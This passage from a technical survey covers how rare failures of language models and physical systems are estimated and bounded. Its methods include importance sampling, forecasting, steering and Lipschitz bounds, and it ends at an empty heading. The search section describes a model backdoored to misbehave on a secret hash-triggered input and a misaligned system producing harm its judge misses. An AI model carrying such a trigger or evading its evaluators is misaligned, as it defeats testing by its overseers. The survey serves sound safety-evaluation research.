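Two of their methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from an altered distribution q that makes the target token more likely, then correct for the alteration. If p(x) is the original probability of input x, the estimate is the average of

p(x)/q(x) if x produces the target, and 0 otherwise.

The correction makes the estimate right on average, but any one estimate can be far off if q almost never produces some of the failures. Suppose a model fails in two ways, one with probability 0.000001 and the other with probability 0.000009. Under q, the first becomes common, while the second has a probability of 0.000001. About 99.9 percent of 1,000-sample batches then miss the second failure and give an estimate near 0.000001, a tenth of the true total. In a batch that includes it once, that sample has a weight of 9 and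 raises the estimate to about 0.009, 900 times the true total.

Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), doesn't need to find a failing input. It records the internal activations from which the model computes its prediction and splits those from each run into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion combinations, and counts how many would produce the target. This assumes that the two parts are independent. If each part strongly favors the target in one run out of 10,000, independence implies that both do so in one run out of 100 million. If they always do so together, the true rate is one in 10,000. QLD chooses the parts to be uncorrelated, but that doesn't rule out such a rare dependence.

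In the tests, both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat a simple Gaussian fit, which was barely better than always giving the same answer. But Wu and Hilton used the true rates to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those rates in practice. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate.

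Parulekar and Liu's own method divides one rare event into a series of more likely ones. It scores how close each activation is to producing the target, keeps the closest, generates new activations from them, and repeats. If a tenth pass at each of six stages, the event has a probability of one in a million. The method had less bias than QLD and scored better on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu say their method estimates risk and doesn't certify safety, since it relies on a fitted distribution of activations that may not match the real one.

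Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related idea to whole answers. As the model generates text, they use its internal representations to shift sampling toward unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. Such methods save the most sampling when a failure has warning signs along the way. If the failure is a narrow spike in flat surroundings, every near miss looks like any other safe case, so nothing guides the sampling.

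### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how a model will behave when it receives far more queries than its developers tested. They start from how often the model would produce an unwanted behavior if it answered a given query repeatedly. Each query then has a probability, which can be tiny without being zero, instead of a single safe or unsafe outcome.

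Their forecast extrapolates from the ten queries with the highest probabilities to a larger number of queries. It assumes a Gumbel tail, which here means that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of about 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has about 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast is then about 10^(−2.7), or 0.002, for 10,000 queries and about 0.017 for 100,000.

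Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability of the tested behavior among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, the behavior was one fixed harmful sentence, whose probability they could compute directly. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted all the queries rather than only the riskiest. The forecasts improve on counting failures because they can estimate the risk of a behavior that no test run has yet produced.

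The forecasts also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that the test set may be too small to show the true tail, but they expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only "slightly more extrapolation" on a graph with logarithmic axes. A separate cause of failure could invalidate that extrapolation. If it affects one query in ten million, a set of 100,000 queries has a 1 percent chance of including a case, but a billion queries would include about 100.

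*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyzes the error of this forecast mathematically. The forecast is typically biased toward overestimating risk, which is the safer direction. But if the test set misses a rare type of query with a high failure rate, the omission offsets this bias and makes the forecast too low. A developer who sees only the test set can't tell which case applies.

### Making the failure more common

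A different approach is to make a failure common, measure it, and calculate back to the original rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) add a vector to a model's activations that makes harmful answers more likely, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the unaltered model would give such answers. On 313 harmful questions, their estimates generally agreed with brute-force counts and used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

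In these tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions when asked once, but to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 attempts. Rewording a question could also change the risk. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.00000013, but it rose to 0.28 for the riskiest of 25 rewordings, which asked for nearly the same thing. The safety function is therefore very steep between these two wordings under any distance that treats them as close, yet testing only the original wording would suggest almost no risk.

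These results are less informative about the smallest probabilities. Angell and colleagues left out questions for which 10,000 ordinary samples produced no harmful answer, so the comparison doesn't check estimates far below one in 10,000. Their forecasts of the worst case among unseen queries also agreed well with the measurements. However, they made the unseen set by randomly splitting 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions, so nearly every unseen query was a rewording of one they had already measured.

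Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, instead blend the model with a less safe variant and follow the failure rate back to the original. Reichherzer and colleagues develop this approach for models that developers have trained to avoid a failure. Their method, ALE, works as follows:

1. Reverse the change that the safety training made to the model's word probabilities, and continue past the original model until failures become common.
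2. Use unlabeled samples to choose a point before the failure rate levels off.
3. Count the failures at that point, and calculate from their word probabilities how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes.
4. Extend this trend as a straight line back to the safety-trained model.

In one example, 124 of 1,024 amplified runs failed, and the target was 5.5 steps away. If the failure rate fell fivefold with each step, the target rate would be about 0.000017. If it fell sixfold, the target rate would be about 0.0000064. A modest error in the slope therefore changes the estimate by a factor of nearly three.

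Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. On longer programming tasks, the two worst were about eight times too low and five times too high. Importance sampling with the same amplified runs did worse when those runs rarely contained the target model's failures. In one case, its estimate was 1.3 percent of the counted rate, and in another, a single rare failure made the estimate 11 times too high.

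This is strong evidence that extrapolation can work for known types of failure, at rates down to a few in 100,000. But Reichherzer and colleagues included only targets with at least five failures in the direct count, so the straight line is untested at lower rates. An error of a factor of three is also too large for estimating a slope. If the true risks in two situations are 1 and 2 in 10,000, estimates with errors of that size could easily put them in the wrong order.

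### What a failed search shows

The best reply to these difficulties is that testers don't have to search at random. An importance sampler or an adversarial search, which changes inputs step by step to provoke a failure, can find hazards that billions of random tests would miss. Access to the model's internal workings helps further. A single failure proves that the hazard exists and can raise the lower bound on L.

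A failed search is harder to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimizer can search the wrong kind of input or get stuck before reaching the worst case. It can also find failures too rare to matter in use. Wu and Hilton note that training a model against one search method generally gives weak protection against others, which suggests that different searches find different hazards. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behavior that the person or program judging its outputs doesn't recognize.

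Wu and Hilton give an extreme example of a search that can't succeed. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is computationally infeasible, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate, and is 2⁻²⁵⁶ if the output behaves like a random string. If a model behaved dangerously only when its input produced that string, a search would find nothing, and the estimate would correctly put the risk from random inputs at practically zero. But someone who built the model using the string from a known input could trigger the dangerous behavior at will.

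Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that input spaces may be too large for search alone to justify confidence that a system will never behave catastrophically. It favors estimates that don't depend on finding a bad input. These could cover hazards that a search misses, but the methods so far rely on an assumption instead, such as QLD's assumption that two parts are independent.

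A failed search, like a run of safe tests, is strong evidence only against hazards it would probably have found. If a search would find a hazard only 10 percent of the time, a failed search lowers a 50 percent chance that the hazard exists to 47 percent. Testers can estimate a search's success rate by planting hazards themselves, but the estimate applies to natural hazards only if they are no harder to find than the planted ones.

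## Outside knowledge that could supply a constant

Neither samples nor a failed search can put an upper limit on how steep f is, so a user who needs one must get it elsewhere. Engineers can sometimes derive a limit from physical law, enforce it by design, or compute it from a network's weights. Otherwise, they may use a prior distribution, an expert, a simulator or a similar system.

### Limits from physics

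A physical system can change only as fast as the available forces and energy allow. On a level road, a 1,000 kg vehicle whose motor pushes with at most 3,000 newtons can gain at most 3 meters per second of speed each second. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) remark in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* that control engineers can often get a Lipschitz bound from simple physical models before collecting any data.

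A heated tank shows how. Let T be its temperature and u the heater's power in watts. The room is at 20 °C. Warming the contents by 1 °C takes 50,000 joules, and the tank loses 20 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the room. Conservation of energy gives

50,000 · dT/dt = u − 20 · (T − 20).

If the heater can deliver at most 2,000 watts, the temperature can't rise faster than 2,000/50,000 = 0.04 °C per second. A tank at 70 °C therefore takes at least 250 seconds to reach 80 °C. The equation also gives a Lipschitz constant for the final temperature as a function of the heater setting. The temperature settles where dT/dt = 0, at T = 20 + u/20, so the constant is 0.05 °C per watt. A setting of 1,000 watts leads to 70 °C, so by the safe-radius rule we know without further testing that every setting up to 1,200 watts keeps the tank at or below 80 °C.

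This is correct only if the equation includes every source of heat. Suppose a chemical reaction adds q watts for each degree above room temperature. The constant becomes 1/(20 − q), which is 0.2 for q = 15 and grows without limit as q approaches 20. If q exceeds 20, the reaction adds heat faster than the tank loses it, and the temperature keeps rising until something fails.

A runaway reaction of this kind destroyed the T2 Laboratories plant in Florida in 2007 and killed four people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the cooling system had failed and that a second reaction, more energetic than the intended one, began above about 199 °C. The company had already completed 174 batches, apparently without recognizing this hazard.

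Limits on the rate of change also constrain the distant future less. When a 1-meter rod with a weight at its tip is balanced upright, a small difference in its starting angle grows about 11-fold in one second and 6,000-fold in three, so a thousandth of a degree becomes about 6 degrees. The laws of motion give a correct Lipschitz constant for the angle after three seconds, but it is too large to be very useful.

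### From a smooth temperature to a sudden accident

The constant of 0.05 limits how fast the temperature changes, but not how fast the risk changes. If the tank bursts whenever its temperature exceeds 80 °C, the safety function drops from 1 to 0 as the setting passes 1,200 watts, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant even though the temperature varies smoothly.

In practice, tanks differ. Suppose the bursting temperature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s degrees. The risk then rises by at most about 0.4/s per degree, the peak height of that distribution. Multiplying by the 0.05 degrees per watt gives

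L ≈ 0.05 × 0.4/s = 0.02/s per watt.

L is 0.02 for s = 1 and 0.2 for s = 0.1. Heat flow determines the 0.05, but only knowledge of how tanks fail can supply s. Better manufacturing makes f steeper because it concentrates the failures around one temperature.

Engineers usually avoid this calculation by applying the safe-radius rule to the temperature itself, with a limit well below the lowest plausible bursting point. They then need to know where the danger starts, but not how abruptly it starts. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the rule also works with any known increasing function of distance that starts at zero in place of L · d. This helps a designer who knows that a quantity can change quickly over short distances but only slowly over long ones.

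Physical knowledge seldom gives a bound on a kernel norm. One exception is for the kernel exp(−|x − x′|) on [−1, 1]. If a function has values between 0 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most L, then its norm is at most √(2 + L²) by the formula in the section on kernel norms, or about 10.1 for L = 10. A similar bound for the Gaussian kernel would require limits on derivatives of every order, which engineers rarely have.

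### Enforcing a bound by design

Designers can also build a limit into a system. For example, a rate limiter restricts how fast a command may change. If it lets the heater's power rise by at most 10 watts per minute, the temperature at which the tank would eventually settle rises by at most 0.5 °C per minute, whatever a learning program requests. This limits changes over time within one run, but the program can still respond differently to two similar situations in separate runs.

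Rate limits can also be dangerous because they delay corrections. In 1993, a Gripen fighter crashed during an air display over Stockholm after the pilot's large, rapid stick movements drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed. The surfaces lagged behind the commands, and the aircraft became uncontrollable.

An interlock blocks a dangerous action unless some condition holds. For example, a switch might cut the heater's power at 75 °C. Suppose the switch prevents a catastrophe with probability at least 0.9999 in every situation. Then f lies between 0.9999 and 1 everywhere. It may still change arbitrarily steeply, but never by more than 0.0001, so the designer may not need a Lipschitz constant.

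The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Leveson and Turner report that an earlier model, the Therac-20, had one of the same software errors. Its independent hardware interlocks kept that error from injuring anyone. The Therac-25's designers had left out those interlocks and relied on software instead.

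The designer of a neural network can limit how much each layer stretches the distance between two inputs. The largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a distance is its spectral norm, so dividing the matrix by this norm sets that factor to 1. If every layer is limited this way and the functions between layers don't increase distances, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

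Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how such limits affect accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 image collection, a small network with a bound of 15.2 and an ordinary one with a bound of 7,618.8 were both about 45 percent accurate. The network with the lower bound stayed more accurate when attackers altered the images.

Constraining the bound reduced accuracy much more for transformers, the networks behind language models. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21 percent of the next tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4 percent for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model's accuracy, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. With a constant that large, the safe-radius rule gives a radius of practically zero.

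The true constant may be far smaller than the 10²⁶⁴ bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the network with that bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the network operates far from the worst case, but a single batch isn't enough to certify this.

### Bounds from a network's weights

Someone who has a network's weights knows the function it computes completely, so the impossibility proofs don't apply. The remaining problem is to compute the constant from the weights.

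A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a fixed vector called the bias, and applies a function such as ReLU to each component. The matrix multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most its spectral norm. Adding the bias leaves the distance unchanged, and ReLU never increases it. The product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

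Programs usually compute a spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. Luo and colleagues describe the method as lightweight and give its rate of convergence. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a slightly low value, and a certificate must include a margin for this error.

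The product of the layers' norms can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give a two-layer example in which y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). The product is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true constant is 0. They cite published tests in which the product was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

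Finding the exact constant is hard even when every weight is known. Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve it efficiently for every network unless a large class of other hard problems can also be solved efficiently. In a ReLU network, each pattern of active and inactive units gives a linear function whose slope is easy to compute, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Exact algorithms skip many of these and can handle some small networks. Upper bounds can still be computed, as the product shows, but a tight one takes a lot of computation in the worst case.

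LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, gets tighter bounds than the product of the layers' norms by using the fact that the slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1. For example, for g(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), adapted from Kuang and colleagues, the product of the norms is √13 × √2, or about 5.1. The slope of g is 3s − 2t, where s and t are the slopes of the two ReLU units. Since s and t both lie between 0 and 1, the slope of g lies between −2 and 3. LipSDP finds the bound of 3 through semidefinite programming, a form of optimization over matrices that computers can solve reliably.

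The true constant in this example is 1, because both units become active at x = 0 and their slopes partly cancel. LipSDP does not give this value because its bound does not depend on the biases, which determine where each unit becomes active. Kuang and colleagues construct networks for which bounds that leave out the biases are arbitrarily loose.

Kuang and colleagues obtained a product of 26.78 for a three-layer network with 100 units per layer, trained to recognize handwritten digits. Rescaling the units without changing the network's output lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a faster relative of LipSDP, reached 17.88 in just under five minutes, and the team expected LipSDP to take several times longer. All three numbers are valid upper bounds, but the true constant is unknown, so nobody can tell how much tighter a bound could be.

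LipSDP is hard to scale because its matrix grows with the network's depth, and *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) again cites this limitation as the reason for faster variants. ECLipsE splits the problem into small ones and solves them layer by layer. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends it to bounds that hold only near a chosen input. The computation grows in proportion to depth, and the bound approaches the exact value as the region around that input shrinks.

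In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) compute bounds quickly by avoiding semidefinite programming. For a random network with 100 layers of 100 units, they lowered the best earlier such bound from 74.57 to 67.64. Their largest networks had 160 units per layer, or roughly 2.5 million weights, whereas developers were already training language models with a trillion parameters in 2025.

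### Network output and risk in the world

Even an exact constant would describe only the network's output. For example, a driving program that always answers "keep going" has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but it stops being safe when a pedestrian steps onto an empty road.

Let R(x, a) be the risk of giving output a in situation x. Suppose the risk changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance between situations when the output stays the same, and by at most L₂ per unit of change in the output. If the network's constant is L₃, then the constant of the overall risk is at most

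L₁ + L₂ · L₃.

The weights supply only L₃. In the driving example, L₃ is 0, but L₁ is very large because a small change in the pedestrian's position changes what the car should do.

Bounds from weights are most useful when engineers know the rest of the system equally well. A feedback loop is stable if the controller's Lipschitz constant times that of the machine it controls is below 1. Suppose physics limits the machine's constant to 0.04, and the controller has the same bounds as the digit network. With the ECLipsE bound, the product is 0.04 × 17.88 = 0.72, so the loop is guaranteed to be stable. If the simple product of norms is used as the controller's bound instead, the result is 1.07, which is too large to guarantee stability. The guarantee therefore depends on both the tighter bound and the 0.04.

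### A constant from a prior

When engineers have no physical limit to use, Lederer and colleagues derive a Lipschitz constant from a Gaussian process prior. They assume that f is a random draw from the process, so the choice of kernel determines which slopes are likely.

For a Gaussian kernel with length scale ℓ, let s be the standard deviation of f at each point. The slope of f at a point follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s/ℓ. The slopes at all points together form another Gaussian process, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value this process reaches. For one input on an interval of length r, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the constant is at most

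σ · √(2 ln(2/δ)) + 12√6 · max(σ, √(r·c)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the slope, and c bounds how fast the covariance between slopes at two points can change. The first term allows for unusually steep draws, and the second is a conservative bound on the average maximum slope.

With s = 0.1, ℓ = 0.2, r = 1 and δ = 0.01, σ is 0.5 and c is about 1.73. The two terms are 1.6 and 38.6, so the bound is about 40. But 99 percent of these functions have a constant below 1.7, according to Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of times a random curve crosses a given level. Lederer and colleagues found their bound to be 10 to 100 times too large in their own example with two inputs.

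The 99 percent probability refers to the prior, meaning that at least 99 percent of the functions the process could generate have a constant of at most 40. It does not measure how often the method would succeed on the one function the user has, so it is not a certificate. Fiedler and colleagues reject the approach for SafeOpt-type algorithms because they treat f as fixed.

The result is therefore only as good as the kernel. The earlier dip from 0.9 to 0.4 has a slope of 50, which is 100 standard deviations under this prior and so practically impossible. Even the very cautious bound of 40 is too low for it. Users often fit the length scale to the data, as Lederer and colleagues did in their example, and the constant then depends on the same samples again. Tokmak and colleagues' random-function method uses a simulation instead of a formula, but it depends on a prior in the same way.

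Overestimating the constant barely widens Lederer and colleagues' error band. They bound the error on an imaginary grid and use the constant only to cover the gaps, which are 10⁻⁸ wide in the example, so even a constant of 1,000 would add only 0.00001. The fine grid itself makes the band wide, however, because their formula then requires about 9.6 standard deviations on either side of the prediction instead of the usual two or three. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023) uses the same construction when the constant is not known beforehand. In the safe-radius rule, by contrast, the constant multiplies the full distance to the new situation, so using 40 instead of 1.7 makes the radius 24 times smaller.

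### Experts

An expert can supply a constant by judging how much risk could differ between two situations. If a radiologist is sure that one extra millimeter of width never raises a spot's cancer risk by more than 5 percentage points, L is 0.05 per millimeter. This value may be wrong if the radiologist is thinking of typical spots and the risk jumps at a particular size.

Evidence on experts' upper and lower limits is discouraging. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976), in *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions*, asked seven prominent geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could be before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer. When the embankment failed, its height was outside all seven ranges. If the engineers' errors had been independent, well-calibrated ranges would all have missed only once in 128 times. The engineers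 all judged the same embankment, so the result is weaker evidence than those odds imply, but it concerns the kind of threshold a safety engineer has to locate.

In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Alpert and Raiffa found a similar pattern on general-knowledge questions. The true value fell outside people's 98 percent ranges more than 40 percent of the time. Neither study involved estimating a Lipschitz constant, and experts who get regular feedback may do better. But an expert on rare catastrophes gets little feedback, so a designer shouldn't treat an elicited limit as a certificate without some record of how accurate that expert's earlier limits were.

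### Simulators

Engineers can simulate as many catastrophes as they like. If they can analyze the simulator's equations, they may also be able to certify a Lipschitz constant for the simulated safety function. To get a constant for the real system, they have to add a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the real and simulated safety functions. The simulator's accuracy alone doesn't provide this second constant, because a simulator that is within 0.01 of the truth everywhere may still miss a ripple that is 0.01 high and extremely steep.

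If the simulator is accurate to within 0.01 everywhere, as claimed, then whenever it gives f = 0.95, the true value is at least 0.94, and no Lipschitz constant is needed. But engineers can compare the simulator with reality only in situations they have been willing to try, so they can't confirm that it is this accurate everywhere.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia involved a model used outside that range. During the launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing. Engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, although the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the tests behind the model. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reports that Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this result, partly because the model had overestimated damage in the earlier tests,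 but overestimates for small impacts were not a reliable guide to a large one. The fatal hole was in a wing panel made of a different material from the tiles.

### Similar systems

Suppose engineers know the exact constants of 19 systems, and a new system comes from the same production process. If nothing distinguishes the new system from the others, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest constant. There is then at least a 95 percent chance that the new system's constant is no larger than the largest of the 19 known ones. This holds only if the known constants were not themselves estimated from samples and the new system doesn't differ from the others in a relevant way.

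The first Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from its predecessor, Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with a maximum of 32,767. According to the inquiry board's 1996 report, the engineers had left this conversion unprotected because they reasoned that the number was physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5's horizontal velocity rose about five times as fast, though still smoothly, and the number exceeded the maximum about 37 seconds into the flight. The guidance computers shut down, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

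### Whether outside knowledge is only earlier data

A skeptic can object that all of this knowledge also came from data. People learned the conservation of energy, the heat capacity of water and the strength of steel from finitely many measurements. If finite data can't certify an upper bound on a regularity constant, older data from other systems can't either. Outside knowledge would then only move the second-order assumption to where fewer people look for it.

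None of these sources provides certainty, as the objection says. But the impossibility proofs concern someone who has only samples of f and knows nothing about how f behaves between them. In the tank, conservation of energy limits that behavior, because a narrow spike in the final temperature would need an extra source of heat that works at one setting and not at its neighbors. Generations of engineers have relied on the same law in very different machines, where violations would have shown up in many other ways, so the evidence for it is far broader than any set of samples from one tank.

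Engineers who know the mechanism can also collect evidence without going near dangerous conditions. For example, they can measure the heater's maximum power on a workbench and the tank's heat loss at 40 °C. An agent that only samples f cannot make these separate measurements.

When a design enforces the limit on the slope, the data have to establish how often the enforcement fails instead of the maximum slope. By the rule of three, about 30,000 bench tests of the heater's cut-off switch without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000 times. At one test per second, that takes a little over eight hours and endangers nobody. The result holds for every situation only if the situation doesn't affect the switch. A switch that sticks at high humidity would again create a hazard in a narrow range of situations, but an engineer can look for such causes by examining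 one small device instead of the whole system.

The skeptic's point is stronger against the claim that a model is complete. At T2 Laboratories, the laws of chemistry and heat held throughout, but there was a reaction that the designers hadn't considered. No general law establishes that a list of heat sources is complete. Engineers have to check this for each system, and the check is much more convincing for a tank of water than for a new chemical process.

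Outside knowledge is least convincing as a source for a constant where no known mechanism links neighboring situations, as with the rewording that sharply raised a language model's risk in Angell and colleagues' tests. No physical law limits how much a change of wording can matter, and the computable bounds from a large transformer's weights are astronomically high. A designer can still limit the harm from any wording by restricting what the model is able to do, for instance by denying it access to a dangerous machine, provided the restriction holds.

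## Deciding when the constant is uncertain

Sometimes neither data nor outside knowledge gives a trustworthy upper bound on the constant, and a designer still has to decide what the agent may do. Several methods work without the constant, but each lacks something a certificate would provide.

### Learning from a mentor without knowing L

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that faces T situations in a row. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes an action's chance of avoiding catastrophe, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T situations minus the agent's. The goal is for regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks about a shrinking share of situations.

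Local generalization, which limits the loss from a borrowed action to L times the distance, isn't enough by itself. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues split the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout, while the other is safe at the edges but gets riskier toward the middle, as fast as L allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the better action can differ from one section to the next, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

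With L = 1 and 10,000 sections, the wrong action has an average risk of only 0.000025. But if the agent meets a million situations and asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. After about 450,000 wrong actions, its chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor never fails.

Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor follows some policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is always right. Their algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight and repeats these steps:

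1. With a fixed probability, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it recommends.
3. Find the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor took that action. If it is farther away than a threshold r, ask the mentor. If not, take the action.

The weights limit how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the threshold limits the cost of each such mistake to L · r. Regret is therefore at most L · r times the number of mistakes. For a class with Littlestone dimension d and situations described by n numbers, the constants in the proof give

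expected regret ≤ 2 · L · d · ln(eT/d) / T^(1/(2n+1)).

A longer horizon T lowers even the total regret, because the designer chooses r based on T. An agent designed for a longer horizon generalizes only from closer situations and asks more questions overall.

### One agent, two values of L

In the simplest case, with n = 1, d = 1 and a horizon of one billion situations, the threshold r is one millionth and the agent makes at most about 43,400 mistakes on average. Each mistake adds at most L millionths to the regret, so expected regret is at most 0.0434 · L.

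If L = 2, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 8.7 percentage points below the mentor's. If L = 20, the limit is 87 points, and above L = 23 it exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing. The algorithm doesn't use L, so the agent asks the same questions and takes the same actions in all three cases, and the user can't tell from its record which limit applies.

The user knows that regret eventually approaches zero, but can't compute the chance of catastrophe by a given date without L. Reaching the limit of 8.7 percentage points on the agent's added risk takes a horizon of one billion situations if L = 2, but about 2.5 trillion if L = 20. The mentor's own risk adds to this, so if the mentor has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole run, the agent's chance could be 11.7 percent even with L = 2.

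The method also needs a lot of help. In this example, step 1 alone produces about 32 million questions, or one for every 32 situations. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. With six inputs and L = 2, the limit on regret falls below 100 points only for horizons beyond about 10³² situations.

In their later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues let the agent's actions affect which situations it meets next and compare its total reward with the mentor's. The shortfall per step approaches zero, but the bound on the total shortfall still grows with T and is again proportional to L. They acknowledge that the agent must measure distances between situations perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

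### Abstaining and deferring

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor but can abstain for a reward of 0. If it commits to acting, the reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The reward for committing has Lipschitz constant L and is positive in one fully familiar situation.

An agent that always commits in the first round can provably have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can reliably learn when committing is worthwhile, because finding out is too dangerous.

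Liaw and Plaut's own algorithm abstains beyond a distance of ln T from the familiar situation. Within that distance, it divides the situations into small cells and commits in each cell until the data show that committing there is harmful. Unlike the mentor algorithm, it takes L as an input, which they list as a limitation.

Entering too large a constant makes this agent less careful. With one input, it abandons a cell of width w only when

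average observed reward + allowance for noise + L · w < 0.

For a million rounds, w is 0.01, so with L = 2 the last term, Lw, is 0.02. If the user enters L = 200 to be safe, the term becomes 2, and the agent will almost certainly keep committing in a cell where the average reward is −1.9. So a designer has to check how an algorithm uses the constant before raising it.

The distance ln T is about 13.8 here regardless of L, but the damage a single commitment can cause within that distance grows with L, from about 28 if L = 2 to about 276 if L = 20.

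*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach in which the agent weighs many possible models of its environment. After an event it has never seen, the agent can't rule out that very low rewards will follow forever. If the possible penalty is large enough, this lowers its expected reward so much that it hands control to a mentor. The guarantee doesn't require L, but it depends on how much weight the agent's prior gave to the true environment, which the user doesn't know either.

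### The break-even constant

A designer can also turn the safe-radius rule around and ask how large L could be before the rule rejects an action. For a measured value y, noise bound E, threshold h and distance d, the break-even constant is

(y − E − h) / d.

With y = 0.9, E = 0, h = 0.8 and d = 0.05, the break-even constant is 0.1/0.05 = 2, so the rule accepts the action only if L is at most 2. A noise bound of 0.02 lowers the break-even constant to 1.6. When there are several tested situations, the largest of their break-even constants applies, because one tested situation is enough to justify the action in the new situation.

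The calculation requires no estimate of L, the steepest slope of f anywhere. An engineer instead has to judge whether f could fall by more than 0.1 between these two situations. Conservation of energy might settle that in the tank example, but probably nothing would settle it for two wordings of a request to a language model.

Observed slopes bound L only from below, so data can lead the rule to reject the action but not to accept it. If the noise-corrected slope between some pair of tested situations is 3, L exceeds 2 and the rule rejects the action. The action may still be safe, because the steep part of f may lie elsewhere.

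Break-even constants also show the value of small steps. An agent that moves 0.05 in five steps of 0.01, and measures 0.9 each time, has a break-even constant of 10 at every step. It can therefore tolerate a slope five times as steep as it could if it made the whole move at once. A spike narrower than 0.01 can still go undetected between two measurements, but its slope must exceed 10 if it reaches below the threshold.

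The same idea works for the mentor algorithm. A user who accepts at most 5 percentage points of extra risk over a billion situations needs L to be at most 1.15.

### Reporting results for a range of bounds

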